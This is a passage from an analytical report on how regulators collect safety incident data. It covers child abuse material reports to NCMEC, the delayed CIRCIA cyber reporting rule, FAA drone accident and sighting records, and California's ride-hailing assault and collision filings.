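US law has a much larger reporting system for online child sexual abuse material. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, has run the CyberTipline since 1998. Federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to it once they actually know of it. A provider needs no approval to launch a messaging app or a photo service, but one that knowingly fails to report can be fined. In 2024 Congress raised the maximum fine for the largest companies to $1 million.

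The same statute requires providers to report the material but not to monitor their users or search for it. Congress left searching voluntary largely for constitutional reasons. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. If Congress ordered companies to search, a court might treat them as agents of the government and throw out the evidence they found without a warrant.

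As a result, the counts mostly reflect how actively companies search for child sexual abuse material. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023. Facebook and Instagram, which scan for known images, sent more than 29 million of them, and Apple sent 267. Apple's customers almost certainly store or share far more of this material than the company reported.

In 2024 the total fell to 20.5 million reports, partly because NCMEC had begun letting companies bundle reports about the same viral image. Those reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents. Meta had also started to encrypt Messenger conversations end to end by default in December 2023, which stops the company from scanning them. The remaining fall of seven million incidents could therefore reflect less abuse, less detection or both.

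Many of the reports are also hard to use. For a 2024 study, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed police, platform staff and NCMEC employees. They found that investigators could not tell which reports would lead to a child in danger and which to someone sharing an old image as a bad joke. Companies often left out details about the user or the file. Some did not state whether an employee had looked at the image, and without that information, NCMEC and the police may need a warrant to open it.

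An extreme case came in 2025, when NCMEC received more than a million reports connected with generative AI. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had sent the vast majority after finding abuse images in material collected to train its models. NCMEC said it could do little with these reports because Amazon had not said where the images came from, which left the police almost nothing to follow up.

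### The long wait for CIRCIA

Neither duty covers an attack that shuts down a pipeline without exposing anyone's personal data. The federal government relied mostly on voluntary reports of such attacks, and Congress grew impatient with that approach after two cases. In 2020 it emerged that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to network software from SolarWinds, which many federal agencies used. In 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to stop pumping fuel to much of the East Coast.

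Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health care will have to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and about any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Governments generally may not regulate or punish a company based solely on its report. This safe harbour addresses the fear, which Coglianese and colleagues described, that disclosure will lead to costly regulation. It also means that CISA may hold information that a company's own regulator cannot act on.

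The reporting duty does not begin until CISA issues a final rule. The agency published a proposal in April 2024, estimating that it would cover about 316,000 organisations and produce some 210,000 reports over roughly a decade. Many of the comments asked CISA to narrow the scope, reduce the burden and bring the rule closer to other federal requirements, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The law firm Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) also describes disputes over what should trigger a report, how soon it should be filed and which records a company must keep.

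The complaint about overlap is plausible. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) reports that participants in a panel held by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, said a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. This wastes the time of people trying to restore service and produces several records of one event that may not match. Howard had to merge duplicates like these by hand in CERT/CC's files.

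Critics also warn that broad definitions and short deadlines will overwhelm CISA with trivial reports. The Dutch experience gives them some support. In the first quarter of 2017, the Dutch data protection authority received 2,300 breach reports, which Bisogni and colleagues noted was more than their upper estimate for the whole United States in a year. They suspected that companies were over-reporting out of caution, since the authority did not publish the notices and a report did little harm to a company's reputation. But the Dutch figure could equally mean that American companies were leaving many breaches unreported.

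Small incidents burden an agency mainly when it cannot sort them. The failed attempts in CERT/CC's early files were useful once Howard had classified them. The 72-hour limit is less severe than a comparison with the 44 days US companies took to notify customers suggests, because a first report to an agency does not require a company to identify every victim or print a letter.

CISA missed its statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final incident reporting rule. In July 2026 it expected to finish by September. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributed part of the delay to a shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October. Days earlier, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting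 the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies could not check this because the draft was not public.

On 10 November 2026 the rule was still pending, more than four years after Congress passed the Act. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else. CISA has at least improved its reporting form. Since 9 November the agency has asked whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and the form describes attackers' behaviour using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a taxonomy security staff already use. Mascellino noted that CISA did not say whether it would use the same form for compulsory reports.

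## Did drone rules produce a reliable safety record?

Drone rules in the United States produced several records of accidents and near misses, but none of them can be used to calculate a reliable accident rate. The records are still worth studying because the same drones flew under two opposite sets of rules at once. A hobbyist could fly one with almost no federal paperwork, while a business needed prior approval.

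Only hobby drone flying was ever close to unregulated. In the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to bring small drones, those under 55 pounds, into the national airspace, but barred it from writing new rules for people who flew them for fun. Hobbyists had to follow the safety guidelines of a national model-aircraft organisation and give way to other aircraft. Businesses had to apply for an exemption, and from September 2014 the FAA considered their applications case by case. Each applicant described its planned flights and how it would limit the risks, and its pilots needed a traditional pilot's certificate.

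By late August 2016, the FAA had granted exemptions to more than 5,000 operators, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018). That month, the FAA's first general rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, took effect. A commercial drone pilot now needed only a new type of certificate, as long as the drone stayed in sight and at or below 400 feet.

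### Forty reports a year

The switch to Part 107 also narrowed what operators had to report. Exemption holders had to tell the FAA about accidents, incidents and malfunctions. Part 107 pilots only have to file a report if someone suffers a serious injury or loses consciousness, or if the drone does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone, and they have ten days to file it.

| | Exemption holders | Part 107 pilots |
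|---|---|---|
| Number | More than 5,000 operators (August 2016) | About 416,000 certified pilots (October 2024) |
| Had to report | Accidents, incidents and malfunctions | Serious injury, loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to other property |
| Reports | 98 cases of damage to the drone and one injury, March 2015 to August 2017 | 41 a year on average |

Exemption holders filed an average of about 40 reports a year, almost the same number as the FAA now gets from a far larger group. The comparison is rough, since one operator could employ several pilots and many operators probably moved to Part 107 after August 2016. It also doesn't show that flying became safer, because a drone that lost power and was wrecked in an empty field was reportable under an exemption but is not under Part 107.

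Such a crash is a near miss for the public, because another drone with the same fault could fall where people are walking. The FAA could have dropped the exemptions and kept the wider reporting duty, because a duty to report malfunctions does not depend on a licence to fly.

FAA's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS) Safety Event Reporting* (2024), a filing to the White House budget office, gives the figure of 41 reports a year. The agency had estimated about 35 in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020) and raised the number after checking how many reports it had received. At 41 a year, the FAA gets roughly one report for every 10,000 certified pilots. That seems low, because repairing a dented car door can cost more than the $500 reporting threshold.

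In the same filing, the FAA stated that no Part 107 report had yet met the National Transportation Safety Board's threshold for a drone accident, which covers any death or serious injury. Either commercial drones had killed or seriously injured nobody in eight years, or pilots had not reported the cases that occurred. Journalists would probably have covered a death but might have missed a serious injury such as a broken wrist.

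Pilots have a reason not to report accidents, because the FAA uses the reports to look for violations of its rules. A pilot who pays for a broken window on the spot may reasonably expect to hear nothing more about it. FAA officials told GAO that they could not know whether exemption holders had reported everything either.

### From the form to the database

Pilots file Part 107 reports through an online form, described in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Part 107 Safety Event Reporting System* (2026). The pilot gives a name, contact details and the city and state, selects the type of harm, and explains what happened in a free-text box. The drone's make, model and registration number are optional. Anyone looking for a defect in one model may therefore have to search the descriptions, which might not name the model.

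The system emails a copy of the report to a regional operations centre, which forwards it to a local FAA office. Inspectors investigate if they think it necessary and, where applicable, enter the case in the Accident/Incident Database System, the agency's authoritative record. The FAA destroys the original report three years after the investigation closes, so a report that was never entered in the database is eventually lost.

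Many drone accidents may be missing from the FAA's records. In August 2022, Welsh asked the FAA for every accident report that drone pilots had filed, in a public-records request titled *Database of sUAS drone accident reports* (Welsh, 2022). A staff member sent him a link to the agency's list of drone sightings and said the agency would take no further action. Welsh replied that he wanted accidents, which pilots have to report, not sightings. The agency then searched its accident database and found 101 records that mentioned a drone, according to a letter to Welsh from FAA official Timothy Adams.

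If pilots had been filing about 35 reports a year, they would have filed roughly 210 by then, but the search found only 101 records, and some of those were not accident reports. One was two short sentences saying that an aircraft coming in to land had passed a drone. So either fewer than half of the pilots' reports had reached the database, or the search terms had missed some that had.

In *A Grounded Theory of UAS Reported Accidents*, Paradis, Mbaye and colleagues, mostly NASA researchers, read all 101 records, dated April 2016 to July 2022. They did not try to calculate accident rates, because some accidents may have gone unreported. Instead, they grouped the accounts by what had gone wrong. Drones lost power, drifted after losing their GPS signal, or fell after being hit by a bird or a bullet. Some flew into a structure during an automatic landing or return to base, a safety feature meant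 to prevent a crash. A few pilots cut themselves on the propellers when reaching up to grab a drone they could not control.

A manufacturer could learn from this that automatic return needs better obstacle avoidance. A regulator could not learn how often it fails.

### Who was flying, and how often

An accident rate also needs a measure of exposure, and at first the FAA did not know who the hobbyists were. It began requiring them to register in December 2015; commercial users already had to. In May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the requirement for hobbyists because Congress had banned new rules for model aircraft. Congress restored it that December. At the end of October 2017, while the requirement was not in force, the FAA still held more than 919,700 registrations, about 820,200 of them from hobbyists. That was almost three times the number of registered crewed aircraft.

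Registration counts are a poor substitute for flight counts because even a complete register would not record how often each drone flies. Registrations also don't match the number of drones, since one hobby registration can cover several, although each commercial drone needs its own. According to FAA figures that NASA presented, 883,094 people had passed the safety test for recreational flyers by October 2024, but there were only about 388,000 recreational registrations. Part of the gap probably comes from very light drones, which hobbyists do not have to register.

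The FAA has therefore surveyed registered users about how much they fly. For 2024, it asked for their total number of flights, counting each take-off and landing as one flight. In another round, it emailed 60,162 registrants. The answers rely on memory, people who never registered receive no invitation, and keen flyers may be more likely to reply. The survey can give a rough national total, but it is much less useful for estimating the accident rate for a particular model or city.

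Remote identification could measure more directly how much drones fly. Since 2023, most drones that need registration have had to broadcast their identity and position by radio. Receivers on the ground can count flights and help investigators trace dangerous flights to the drones' owners.

ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, used receivers near US airports to pick up drones' identification broadcasts for its *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*. Commercial UAV News' *The report that might explain the delay in Part 108* said that only about half of Part 107 drones complied with the broadcasting rule by mid-April 2025. Most of the signals the receivers picked up came from within a mile. The count therefore covers compliant drones near a receiver. Pilots who ignore the broadcasting rule may well ignore others, so the missing flights are probably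 riskier than the ones in the data. The researchers recommended making remote identification more effective and collecting more data.

### Six thousand sightings

The FAA's largest collection of drone reports comes from people who were not flying the drones. Between February 2014 and April 2018, airline pilots, private pilots and others reported 6,117 sightings of drones that seemed to be flying unsafely, often near an airport or another aircraft. The annual number rose from 233 in 2014 to 1,218 in 2015, 1,840 in 2016 and 2,185 in 2017.

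FAA officials told GAO that they could not verify most of these reports. Radar rarely detects a small drone, and usually nobody finds the drone or its pilot. From a cockpit, a drone is hard to tell from a bird or a balloon, partly because an aircraft flying at 150 knots covers 500 feet in about two seconds. Some of the drones may have been flying legally. In several cases a pilot reported that a drone had hit the aircraft, but investigators blamed a bird, another object or a structural failure. The FAA generally stored the reports without checking whether they were valid.

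Two groups read largely the same reports and disagreed about how dangerous the reported incidents were. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents hobbyists, examined reports from November 2014 to August 2015 and classed about 4 per cent as near misses. Arthur Holland Michel and Dan Gettinger of Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone examined reports from December 2013 to September 2015 and found close encounters in about 36 per cent.

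Most of this ninefold difference probably comes from definitions. The Academy counted reports that used terms such as "near miss" or "near collision." Michel and Gettinger also counted any report in which the drone came within 500 feet of a crewed aircraft, the pilot took evasive action, or the pilot described the drone as dangerously close. A report that read "drone 200 feet off left wing, turned right to avoid" would be included in their count but could easily be left out of the Academy's.

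The FAA defines a near mid-air collision as any approach within 500 feet or any case in which a pilot reports a collision hazard, which is closer to Bard's definition. But the Academy's caution was reasonable, because a wrong guess at the drone's distance can make a harmless sighting look like a close encounter.

A separate FAA series, also based on pilots' impressions, gives a figure in between. Pilots reported 143 near mid-air collisions of all kinds in 2014, 145 in 2015, 302 in 2016 and 385 in 2017, according to DRONELIFE (2019), a trade publication. The FAA attributed the rise to drones, which it said accounted for more than half of all reports. If that share held in 2017, between 193 and 385 of the reports involved drones, equivalent to 9 to 18 per cent of that year's sightings.

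Observers on the ground produced more reliable records. The US Park Police recorded 47 drones in places such as Washington's parkland between January 2013 and January 2016. Officers contacted the pilot in 37 of those cases and issued 19 citations. The US Forest Service recorded 59 drones that interfered with firefighting in 2015 and 2016, and in 32 cases the drone disrupted the work, for example by forcing an aircraft to leave. Staff at several agencies were confident in their records because they had been close enough to identify the object or had spoken to the pilot. The numbers are small, but the records include where each incident happened and often what resulted.

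### What drone pilots told NASA

Pilots can also report their own mistakes through a voluntary, confidential system that NASA runs for the FAA. NASA does not tell the FAA who filed a report, and the FAA offers those who report some immunity from penalties. Drone pilots were slow to use the system. Only 38 of the 246 drone-related reports between January 2005 and August 2016 came from someone flying a drone. NASA accepts reports from anyone involved in a drone flight, including visual observers.

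Sun and Hubbard (2025), in *An Examination of UAS Incidents*, analysed reports from this system about flights under Part 107. Of the 150 incidents they broke down by type of airspace, 95 involved a drone entering airspace without permission or otherwise breaking its limits there. Only six were near misses with a crewed aircraft. In uncontrolled airspace, however, where a drone pilot generally needs no clearance, 20 of the 38 reports involved equipment trouble, and ten drones crashed or flew away.

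Nearly two-thirds of the drone reports describe airspace violations, but that share can't be applied to all drone incidents. Pilots who have broken a rule benefit most from the offer of immunity, so they have the strongest reason to report. NASA warns that the number of reports sets only a minimum for the number of events, and sees the real value in the written accounts.

Those accounts explain why pilots made mistakes, which a count cannot do. One pilot had permission to fly up to 100 feet but climbed to 158 after looking at an FAA website and misreading the limit as metres. Another crew changed its flight area and forgot that the new one had a lower ceiling, then suggested a simpler display in the system that grants permission. The FAA could act on either report without knowing how common the error was.

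In a third case, a drone crashed after apparently losing its GPS signal in an area where low-flying aircraft often passed. The pilots' employer told them they would lose their jobs if they disclosed the accident, and a team secretly recovered the wreck. Even without that threat, Part 107 would probably not have required a report if the drone had damaged only itself. The case became known because the FAA promised confidentiality to people who reported incidents.

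### Injuries and test collisions

Hospital records include drone injuries that pilots do not report. The Consumer Product Safety Commission collects emergency-room records from a sample of about 100 US hospitals and uses them to estimate national injury totals for thousands of products. These records cover hobbyists, whom the Part 107 reporting duty leaves out, and do not depend on the pilot's honesty. But, as with the cybercrime loss surveys, a few extra cases in the sample can considerably change the national estimate for an uncommon injury. The records also contain more detail about the injury than the flight, so they are of little use for finding out whether the pilot was working or which rule might have prevented the injury.

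Laboratory tests deal with the rarer and more frightening possibility, a collision with an aircraft. Engineers fire a drone at a wing or windscreen and measure the damage. To estimate the risk, a regulator has to combine that result with two other quantities:

expected damage = flights × collisions per flight × damage per collision

Laboratory tests supply the last term, and surveys give a rough estimate of the first. Sightings are a poor source for the middle term, the collision rate, because most are unverified and hardly any involve contact. Very few collisions had been confirmed by 2018. In September 2017 a drone hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island, New York, causing minor damage, and a month later another hit a passenger aircraft in Canada. Two events are too few to calculate a useful rate.

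### What the FAA did with its data

FAA policy tells staff to judge a hazard by its likelihood and severity. GAO found in 2018 that the agency had not done this consistently for small drones. Officials said they sometimes lacked the data and in other cases relied on expert judgement, which the policy allows. In October 2019 the FAA adopted a procedure for managers to review risk decisions about waivers and exemptions, and GAO marked its recommendation as implemented. The procedure allowed managers to catch careless reasoning, but it did not improve the weak data behind the decisions.

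A second GAO audit, on enforcement, found in October 2019 that the FAA had not fully analysed the drone safety data it already held. Its inspectors' database did not record incidents by type of aircraft, so staff had to find the drone cases by keyword. The agency also had no plan to identify the data it needed to judge whether its oversight was succeeding.

Inspectors said the most useful information for investigations generally came from state and local police. But nine of the eleven police agencies the auditors interviewed said officers might not know how to respond to a drone incident or what to tell the FAA.

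The FAA nevertheless told the auditors that small drones generally posed less risk than crewed aircraft, because it had heard of no deaths and very few injuries since it published Part 107 in 2016. This evidence is persuasive about deaths, which are hard to hide, but much less so about injuries, because the agency already knew that its data were incomplete.

Requiring prior approval did not guarantee that the FAA learned more. GAO's *Drones* (2023) found that the agency had no formal process for drawing lessons from its pilot programmes or from waivers to Part 107, its main sources of experience with complex flights. Operators had needed the agency's permission in both cases.

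Some evidence suggests that the FAA had learned from an older set of approvals. Before the general rule, Part 107, public bodies flew drones under individually tailored certificates. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit aviation group, described FAA documents that tallied these bodies' safety reports from 2009 to 2014. The foundation treated those documents as a guide to the agency's thinking when it proposed the general rule.

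### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

The FAA's next large decision concerns drones that fly too far away for the pilot to see them, as most delivery drones must. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Part 107 forbids this for most commercial drones unless the operator gets an individual waiver. Requiring permission gives the agency some leverage over operators, and according to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration*, it collects flight data from those that fly complex missions of this kind to help it write policy and standards.

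In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace most of these waivers with a standard route to approval. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, drones would stay at or below 400 feet and take off from designated sites with controlled access, inside FAA-approved boundaries. The proposal also covers operator authorisation, aircraft standards, separation from other traffic, and cybersecurity. Operators would still need permission, but for routine operations rather than for each exception to the rules.

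Some of the people who would share that airspace are already worried. AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* reports that a fifth of agricultural aircraft operators reported unsafe encounters with drones in 2025. Crop-dusting pilots fly low and have trouble seeing drones. They also have an interest in stricter rules, and the share of operators reporting encounters doesn't measure how many occur per flight. Remote identification could eventually provide that rate if enough drones broadcast and enough receivers pick up their signals.

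The FAA reopened the public comment period in January 2026 and in February refused requests to extend it. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July (Harrison 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way on 3 December, with a deadline that month (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final text was not public, so operators did not yet know which incidents they would have to report, or whether they would also have to report their flight hours.

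## Did ride-hailing companies' safety records reach regulators?

Ride-hailing companies recorded trips and complaints in detail, but regulators received only part of that record, often late and in a form that did not allow comparison. Companies such as Uber and Lyft use an app to match passengers with drivers, who usually drive their own cars. To set a fare, the app has to log who travelled, when, from where and how far. The companies therefore knew almost exactly how much people used their services, while the FAA had to email drone owners to ask how often they flew. Passengers could also complain through the app, which linked each complaint to a driver and trip.

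A lawsuit in San Francisco made one Uber driver's file public. San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, described it in an early 2020 investigation. Four passengers complained about the man's driving on 31 May 2015, one of them after two near-crashes. Four weeks later another wrote that he seemed drunk or high. Uber's staff apologised and promised to follow up. By March 2016 the file held about two dozen complaints, mostly about speeding, aggression and other dangerous driving. That month the driver hit a stationary car at 45 mph in a 25 mph zone, injuring his two passengers and the other motorist, who later needed neck surgery.

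The driver testified that he had never heard of any complaints. Uber, which denied liability, suspended him, let him drive again, and removed him only after another collision less than a month later. The company argued that passengers' complaints about him were confidential business information. The injured people's lawyers could not file the complaints in open court until a judge rejected that claim in October 2018, two and a half years after the crash.

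### Footnote 42

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) was supposed to receive this kind of information every year. Uber, Lyft and Sidecar had started operating without permits, and in 2012 the commission ordered them to stop and fined each $20,000. They replied that they were technology companies and outside its jurisdiction. The commission never enforced the orders. It let the companies continue under interim safety and insurance terms while it wrote rules for them, and in September 2013 California became the first state to legalise ride-hailing.

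The 2013 rules required a permit, criminal background checks, insurance and an annual report. The report had to list the company's trip requests and every "accident or other incident" involving a driver, with the date, time, cause and any money paid. In 2016 the commission added assaults, harassment and driver suspensions. The rules were close to Grossman's 2015 proposal to let companies operate in exchange for data, except that he wanted the public to be able to audit the data.

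Footnote 42 of the 2013 decision required companies to file the reports confidentially unless the commission later made charter carriers, such as limousine firms, report publicly, which it never did. This sentence was not in the draft that the commission circulated for comment. Marzia Zafar, the official who drafted the rules, told San Francisco Public Press that she did not quite remember why she had added it, but that Uber and Lyft had lobbied constantly for secrecy. She also thought it unfair to make them publish data that their competitors did not. Her concern was reasonable, but the commission could have addressed it by asking the competitors for reports too.

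The commission could use the secret reports itself, but a lack of staff largely prevented it from doing so. Garrett Toy, a commission lawyer, wrote in June 2019 that a single employee had worked on ride-hailing companies "for much of the past three years" and that the agency had "unfortunately done little analysis". Its only reports on ride-hailing accidents had been a set of slides from 2015 and a joint study of insurance claims. The commission also had not always received the data. It fined an Uber subsidiary $7.6 million for failing to file required reports and settled a similar case with Lyft for $30,000.

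The slides show that the reports could mislead even when someone added them up. The companies reported about one accident per million miles in September 2013 and about 17 in August 2015. A commission spokeswoman suggested that the first figure was low because companies did not yet have reporting systems, so much of the rise may have come from better reporting. The rules also did not define "accident" or "incident". The 2015 total included at least 100 cases of a car rolling over a customer's foot, so it is unwise to compare the rate with police figures for ordinary drivers.

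The insurance study covered 9,388 claims that led to payments between 2014 and 2016, worth $185.6 million. The commission could have matched cases across the two lists of accidents to estimate how many were missing from both, but Toy's account suggests that it did not try. Other agencies' records were also incomplete. The California Highway Patrol did not record whether a crashed car was working for a ride-hailing company. San Francisco's police started recording this for fatal crashes in 2018, and by August 2019 had linked ride-hailing vehicles to seven of the city's 47 traffic deaths.

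### Thirty times as many assaults

In March 2020 the commission deleted footnote 42 for future reports and required companies to justify any secrecy. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), a local planning agency, requested the 2020 reports, which covered September 2019 to August 2020, and received redacted copies in February 2022. SFCTA's *TNCs 2020* (2023) was the first broad analysis of the companies' filings. The incident counts below come from a later San Francisco Public Press article, and the other figures come from SFCTA's *Executive Summary*.

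| California, September 2019 to August 2020 | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 14,805 | 11,877 |
| Assaults and harassment | 1,573 | 18,178 |
| Drunk-driving complaints | 7,294 | 7,745 |
| Traffic citations | 7,711 | 6,259 |
| Required public data present and unredacted | 99.99% | 36% |
| Difference between the company's two totals for completed trips | 9.3 million (6%) | 49.7 million (81%) |

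Lyft reported three times as many safety incidents per trip as Uber, and 30 times as many assaults and harassments per trip, but hardly anyone believed that Lyft was 30 times as dangerous. The form was for reporting drivers whom the company had suspended or removed after an allegation. Lyft told San Francisco Public Press that it had entered every complaint record, including duplicates and cases in which it had not suspended the driver. Uber said it had entered the actual number of drivers it suspended or removed, and denied under-reporting.

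The commission had let companies use their own definitions. McGraw Center's *California Failed to Consistently Track Ride Hailing Harassment and Assault Complaints* quotes a commission spokeswoman as saying that "each TNC defines that data" (TNC is the commission's abbreviation for a ride-hailing company). In January 2022 the commission confirmed that companies had used varying definitions of sexual assault since at least 2017.

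The comparison with Uber also depends on which of Lyft's two trip totals is used. If the 81 per cent is measured from the smaller total, the two totals were about 61 million and 111 million. With 61 million trips, Lyft's rate of assaults and harassment is about 30 times Uber's, and its collision rate is about double. With 111 million, Lyft's rate of assaults and harassment is about 16 times Uber's, and the collision rates are nearly the same. A regulator could not have told from these filings whether Lyft's drivers crashed more often than Uber's.

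Shared definitions appear to remove most of the thirtyfold gap between Uber and Lyft in the California filings. For their national safety reports, both companies classify sexual assaults using a taxonomy from RALIANCE, an organisation that works to end sexual violence. In 2021 and 2022, the five most serious types occurred on about 0.0001 per cent of Uber trips and between 0.00016 and 0.00019 per cent of Lyft trips, so Lyft's rate was less than twice Uber's. The national reports cover different years and types of conduct from the California filings, but neither difference seems likely to account for the thirtyfold gap.

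The commission voted in June 2022 to require uniform definitions for assault and harassment, but not for collisions or other incidents. Some of the companies' figures had already become more consistent. In the 2021 reports, Uber's two trip totals matched and Lyft's differed by 0.004 per cent.

Even the flawed 2020 reports showed possible violations that a regulator could have investigated. They listed 1.3 million instances of a driver driving for more than ten hours in a day. State law limits passenger driving to ten hours in any 24 unless the driver has had eight consecutive hours off. SFCTA could not establish how many of these instances were illegal, and it knew of no public enforcement action over them.

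### Six years of rulings on secrecy

For years, the commission also made people complete an internal appeal process before they could sue for its records, and it used this rule to block requests about thousands of collisions and assaults on Uber and Lyft rides. A court rejected the practice in 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Court says California utilities commission must obey state Public Records Act* (2022).

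The older reports took longer to become public. In December 2023 the commission decided to release those for 2014 to 2019, as proposed in CPUC's *Decision Requiring Transportation Network Companies to Submit Their Annual Reports* (2023). After more appeals and extensions, the companies had until 31 March 2026 to submit public versions. An online directory from CPUC (2026) lists Uber's 2014 files with dates in April 2026. They include a file on problems with drivers that Uber had prepared in October 2014, more than eleven years before it became public.

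The companies argued that trip data in newer reports were trade secrets and could expose passengers' private lives. Lyft warned that someone who knew roughly when and where a partner had been picked up might learn from the data that the partner had gone to a clinic or a lover's home. In its August 2025 *Decision Resolving Pending Transportation Network Company Claims of Confidentiality*, the CPUC accepted that the data were trade secrets but found the privacy argument speculative. It ordered the companies to publish their 2021 to 2024 reports with exact coordinates removed and times rounded to the nearest half-hour.

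Lyft appealed, and in October the commission suspended most of the order. In July 2026 it conceded that it had applied the wrong legal test by weighing the public interest in disclosure against the interest in secrecy. California law does not allow that general balancing once a record qualifies as a trade secret. Whoever wants the data released must show specifically that keeping them secret would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". Under CPUC's *Order Granting Limited Rehearing of Decision 25-08-035* (2026), the commission will reconsider that question and the privacy claim for the 2021 to 2024 reports and all later ones.

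The dispute is mostly about trip data, which are needed to calculate accident rates. Cities can use individual trip records to plan roads or look for discrimination, but a basic accident rate can be calculated from just the number of trips, perhaps by month and district. The commission could publish those totals with much less risk to passengers. The August 2025 decision would let companies remove the type and description of an alleged sexual assault from the public version. Outsiders might then be able to count assault reports but not tell which ones alleged rape and which alleged an offensive remark.

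California's *Public Utilities Code section 5436*, reproduced on Public.Law, required the state's Public Utilities Commission to publish the average annual number of ride-hailing accidents for 2022 to 2024 by February 2026. It forbids the commission to give separate figures for each company, so passengers cannot use the number to choose between Uber and Lyft.

### The $59 million penalty

The commission's hardest fight over incident data began in December 2019, when Uber voluntarily published a US safety report. The report listed nearly 6,000 sexual assaults, reported by passengers and drivers, on 2.3 billion trips in 2017 and 2018. The commission asked Uber how many of the assaults were in California, how it had handled them, and who the witnesses were. The commission's rules had required assault data since 2016, so its need to ask for the California total suggests that it could make little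 use of the reports it already held.

Uber refused to identify victims without their consent. In December 2020 an administrative judge fined Uber $59 million and said it could lose its California permits if it did not pay and cooperate. Claims Journal's *Uber Appeals $59M California Fine Over Sexual Assault Data Request* (2021) reported that the judge accepted codes in place of victims' names but did not reduce the fine. Uber appealed, arguing that a call from a government investigator could retraumatise a survivor. RAINN, a national organisation that supports survivors of sexual violence, also objected.

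Although privacy was a strong objection to the demand for names, it was a weak reason to withhold numbers. A regulator needs dates, places, incident categories and the company's response to compare companies or find a failure in driver screening. If the survivor agrees, it can also follow up a case identified only by a code.

Uber also warned that the penalty would have "a chilling effect" on other companies considering safety reports, according to ABC News' *California hits Uber with $59 million fine over sex assault data* (2020). Lyft had promised a report but had not yet released it. A company that had watched Uber publish voluntarily and then face a fine could reasonably have concluded that it was safer not to publish, which is the incentive Coglianese and colleagues described. But Lyft published its first safety report in October 2021, while Uber's case was still open. A reporting duty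 that covered every company equally would also have removed the disadvantage of publishing first.

The commission, Uber and RAINN settled in December 2021. Uber agreed to pay about $9 million. Most of the money was for a state crime victims' fund and work on industry safety standards, and only $150,000 was a penalty. Uber also agreed to provide assault data in a form that protected survivors. According to SFCTA's *Appendix A*, the settlement also required Uber and the commission's enforcement staff to propose lifting the presumption of secrecy from the 2014 to 2019 reports.

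### 12,522 or 400,181

Uber's three voluntary safety reports cover 2017 to 2022 and list 12,522 sexual assaults in the United States. In August 2025, The New York Times reported, based on sealed court records, that Uber had received 400,181 reports of sexual assault or sexual misconduct over the same six years, or about one every eight minutes.

The RALIANCE taxonomy has 21 categories. Uber published figures for only the five most serious, which range from unwanted kissing to rape, while the larger number, 400,181, covers all 21. Uber replied that about three-quarters of those reports concerned less serious conduct, such as flirting, comments on someone's appearance or explicit language. It said that it had not audited the reports and that some might be mistaken or come from people seeking a refund. Uber provided about 6.3 billion trips in those years, so the published assaults amount to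 one in roughly 500,000 trips and all reports to one in roughly 16,000.

Lyft later published data that help test this reply. The data, released in May 2026, cover its reports for 2021 and 2022 in the categories that it, too, had left out. GAO's *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026) gives the full breakdown, which is grouped here.

| Lyft, 2021 and 2022 | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five most serious types of sexual assault | 1,752 | 2% |
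| Other unwanted touching, and attempts at touching or kissing | 6,720 | 9% |
| Masturbation or indecent exposure | 3,673 | 5% |
| Flirting, staring, personal questions, and comments about appearance or sex | 57,799 | 75% |
| Other, including requests for sex, threats and unspecified reports | 7,501 | 10% |
| Total | 77,445 | |

Uber's statement that three-quarters of its reports were less serious is believable, since the share at Lyft was almost the same. The two companies also published similar shares of all their reports, 3 per cent at Uber and 2 per cent at Lyft. But the categories they omitted also include conduct that most passengers would want to know about. Lyft received more than twice as many reports of masturbation or indecent exposure as of the five types of assault in its safety reports. If the more serious quarter of Uber's reports was similar to Lyft's, tens of thousands of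 Uber's unpublished reports described physical contact, attempted contact or exposure.

Uber told GAO that reports in the other 16 categories were more subjective and harder to classify consistently. That is a better reason to publish them separately with a warning, as Lyft did, than to withhold them, because verbal harassment may be an early sign of a dangerous driver. Only Uber could check whether drivers with several minor complaints were more likely to assault someone later.

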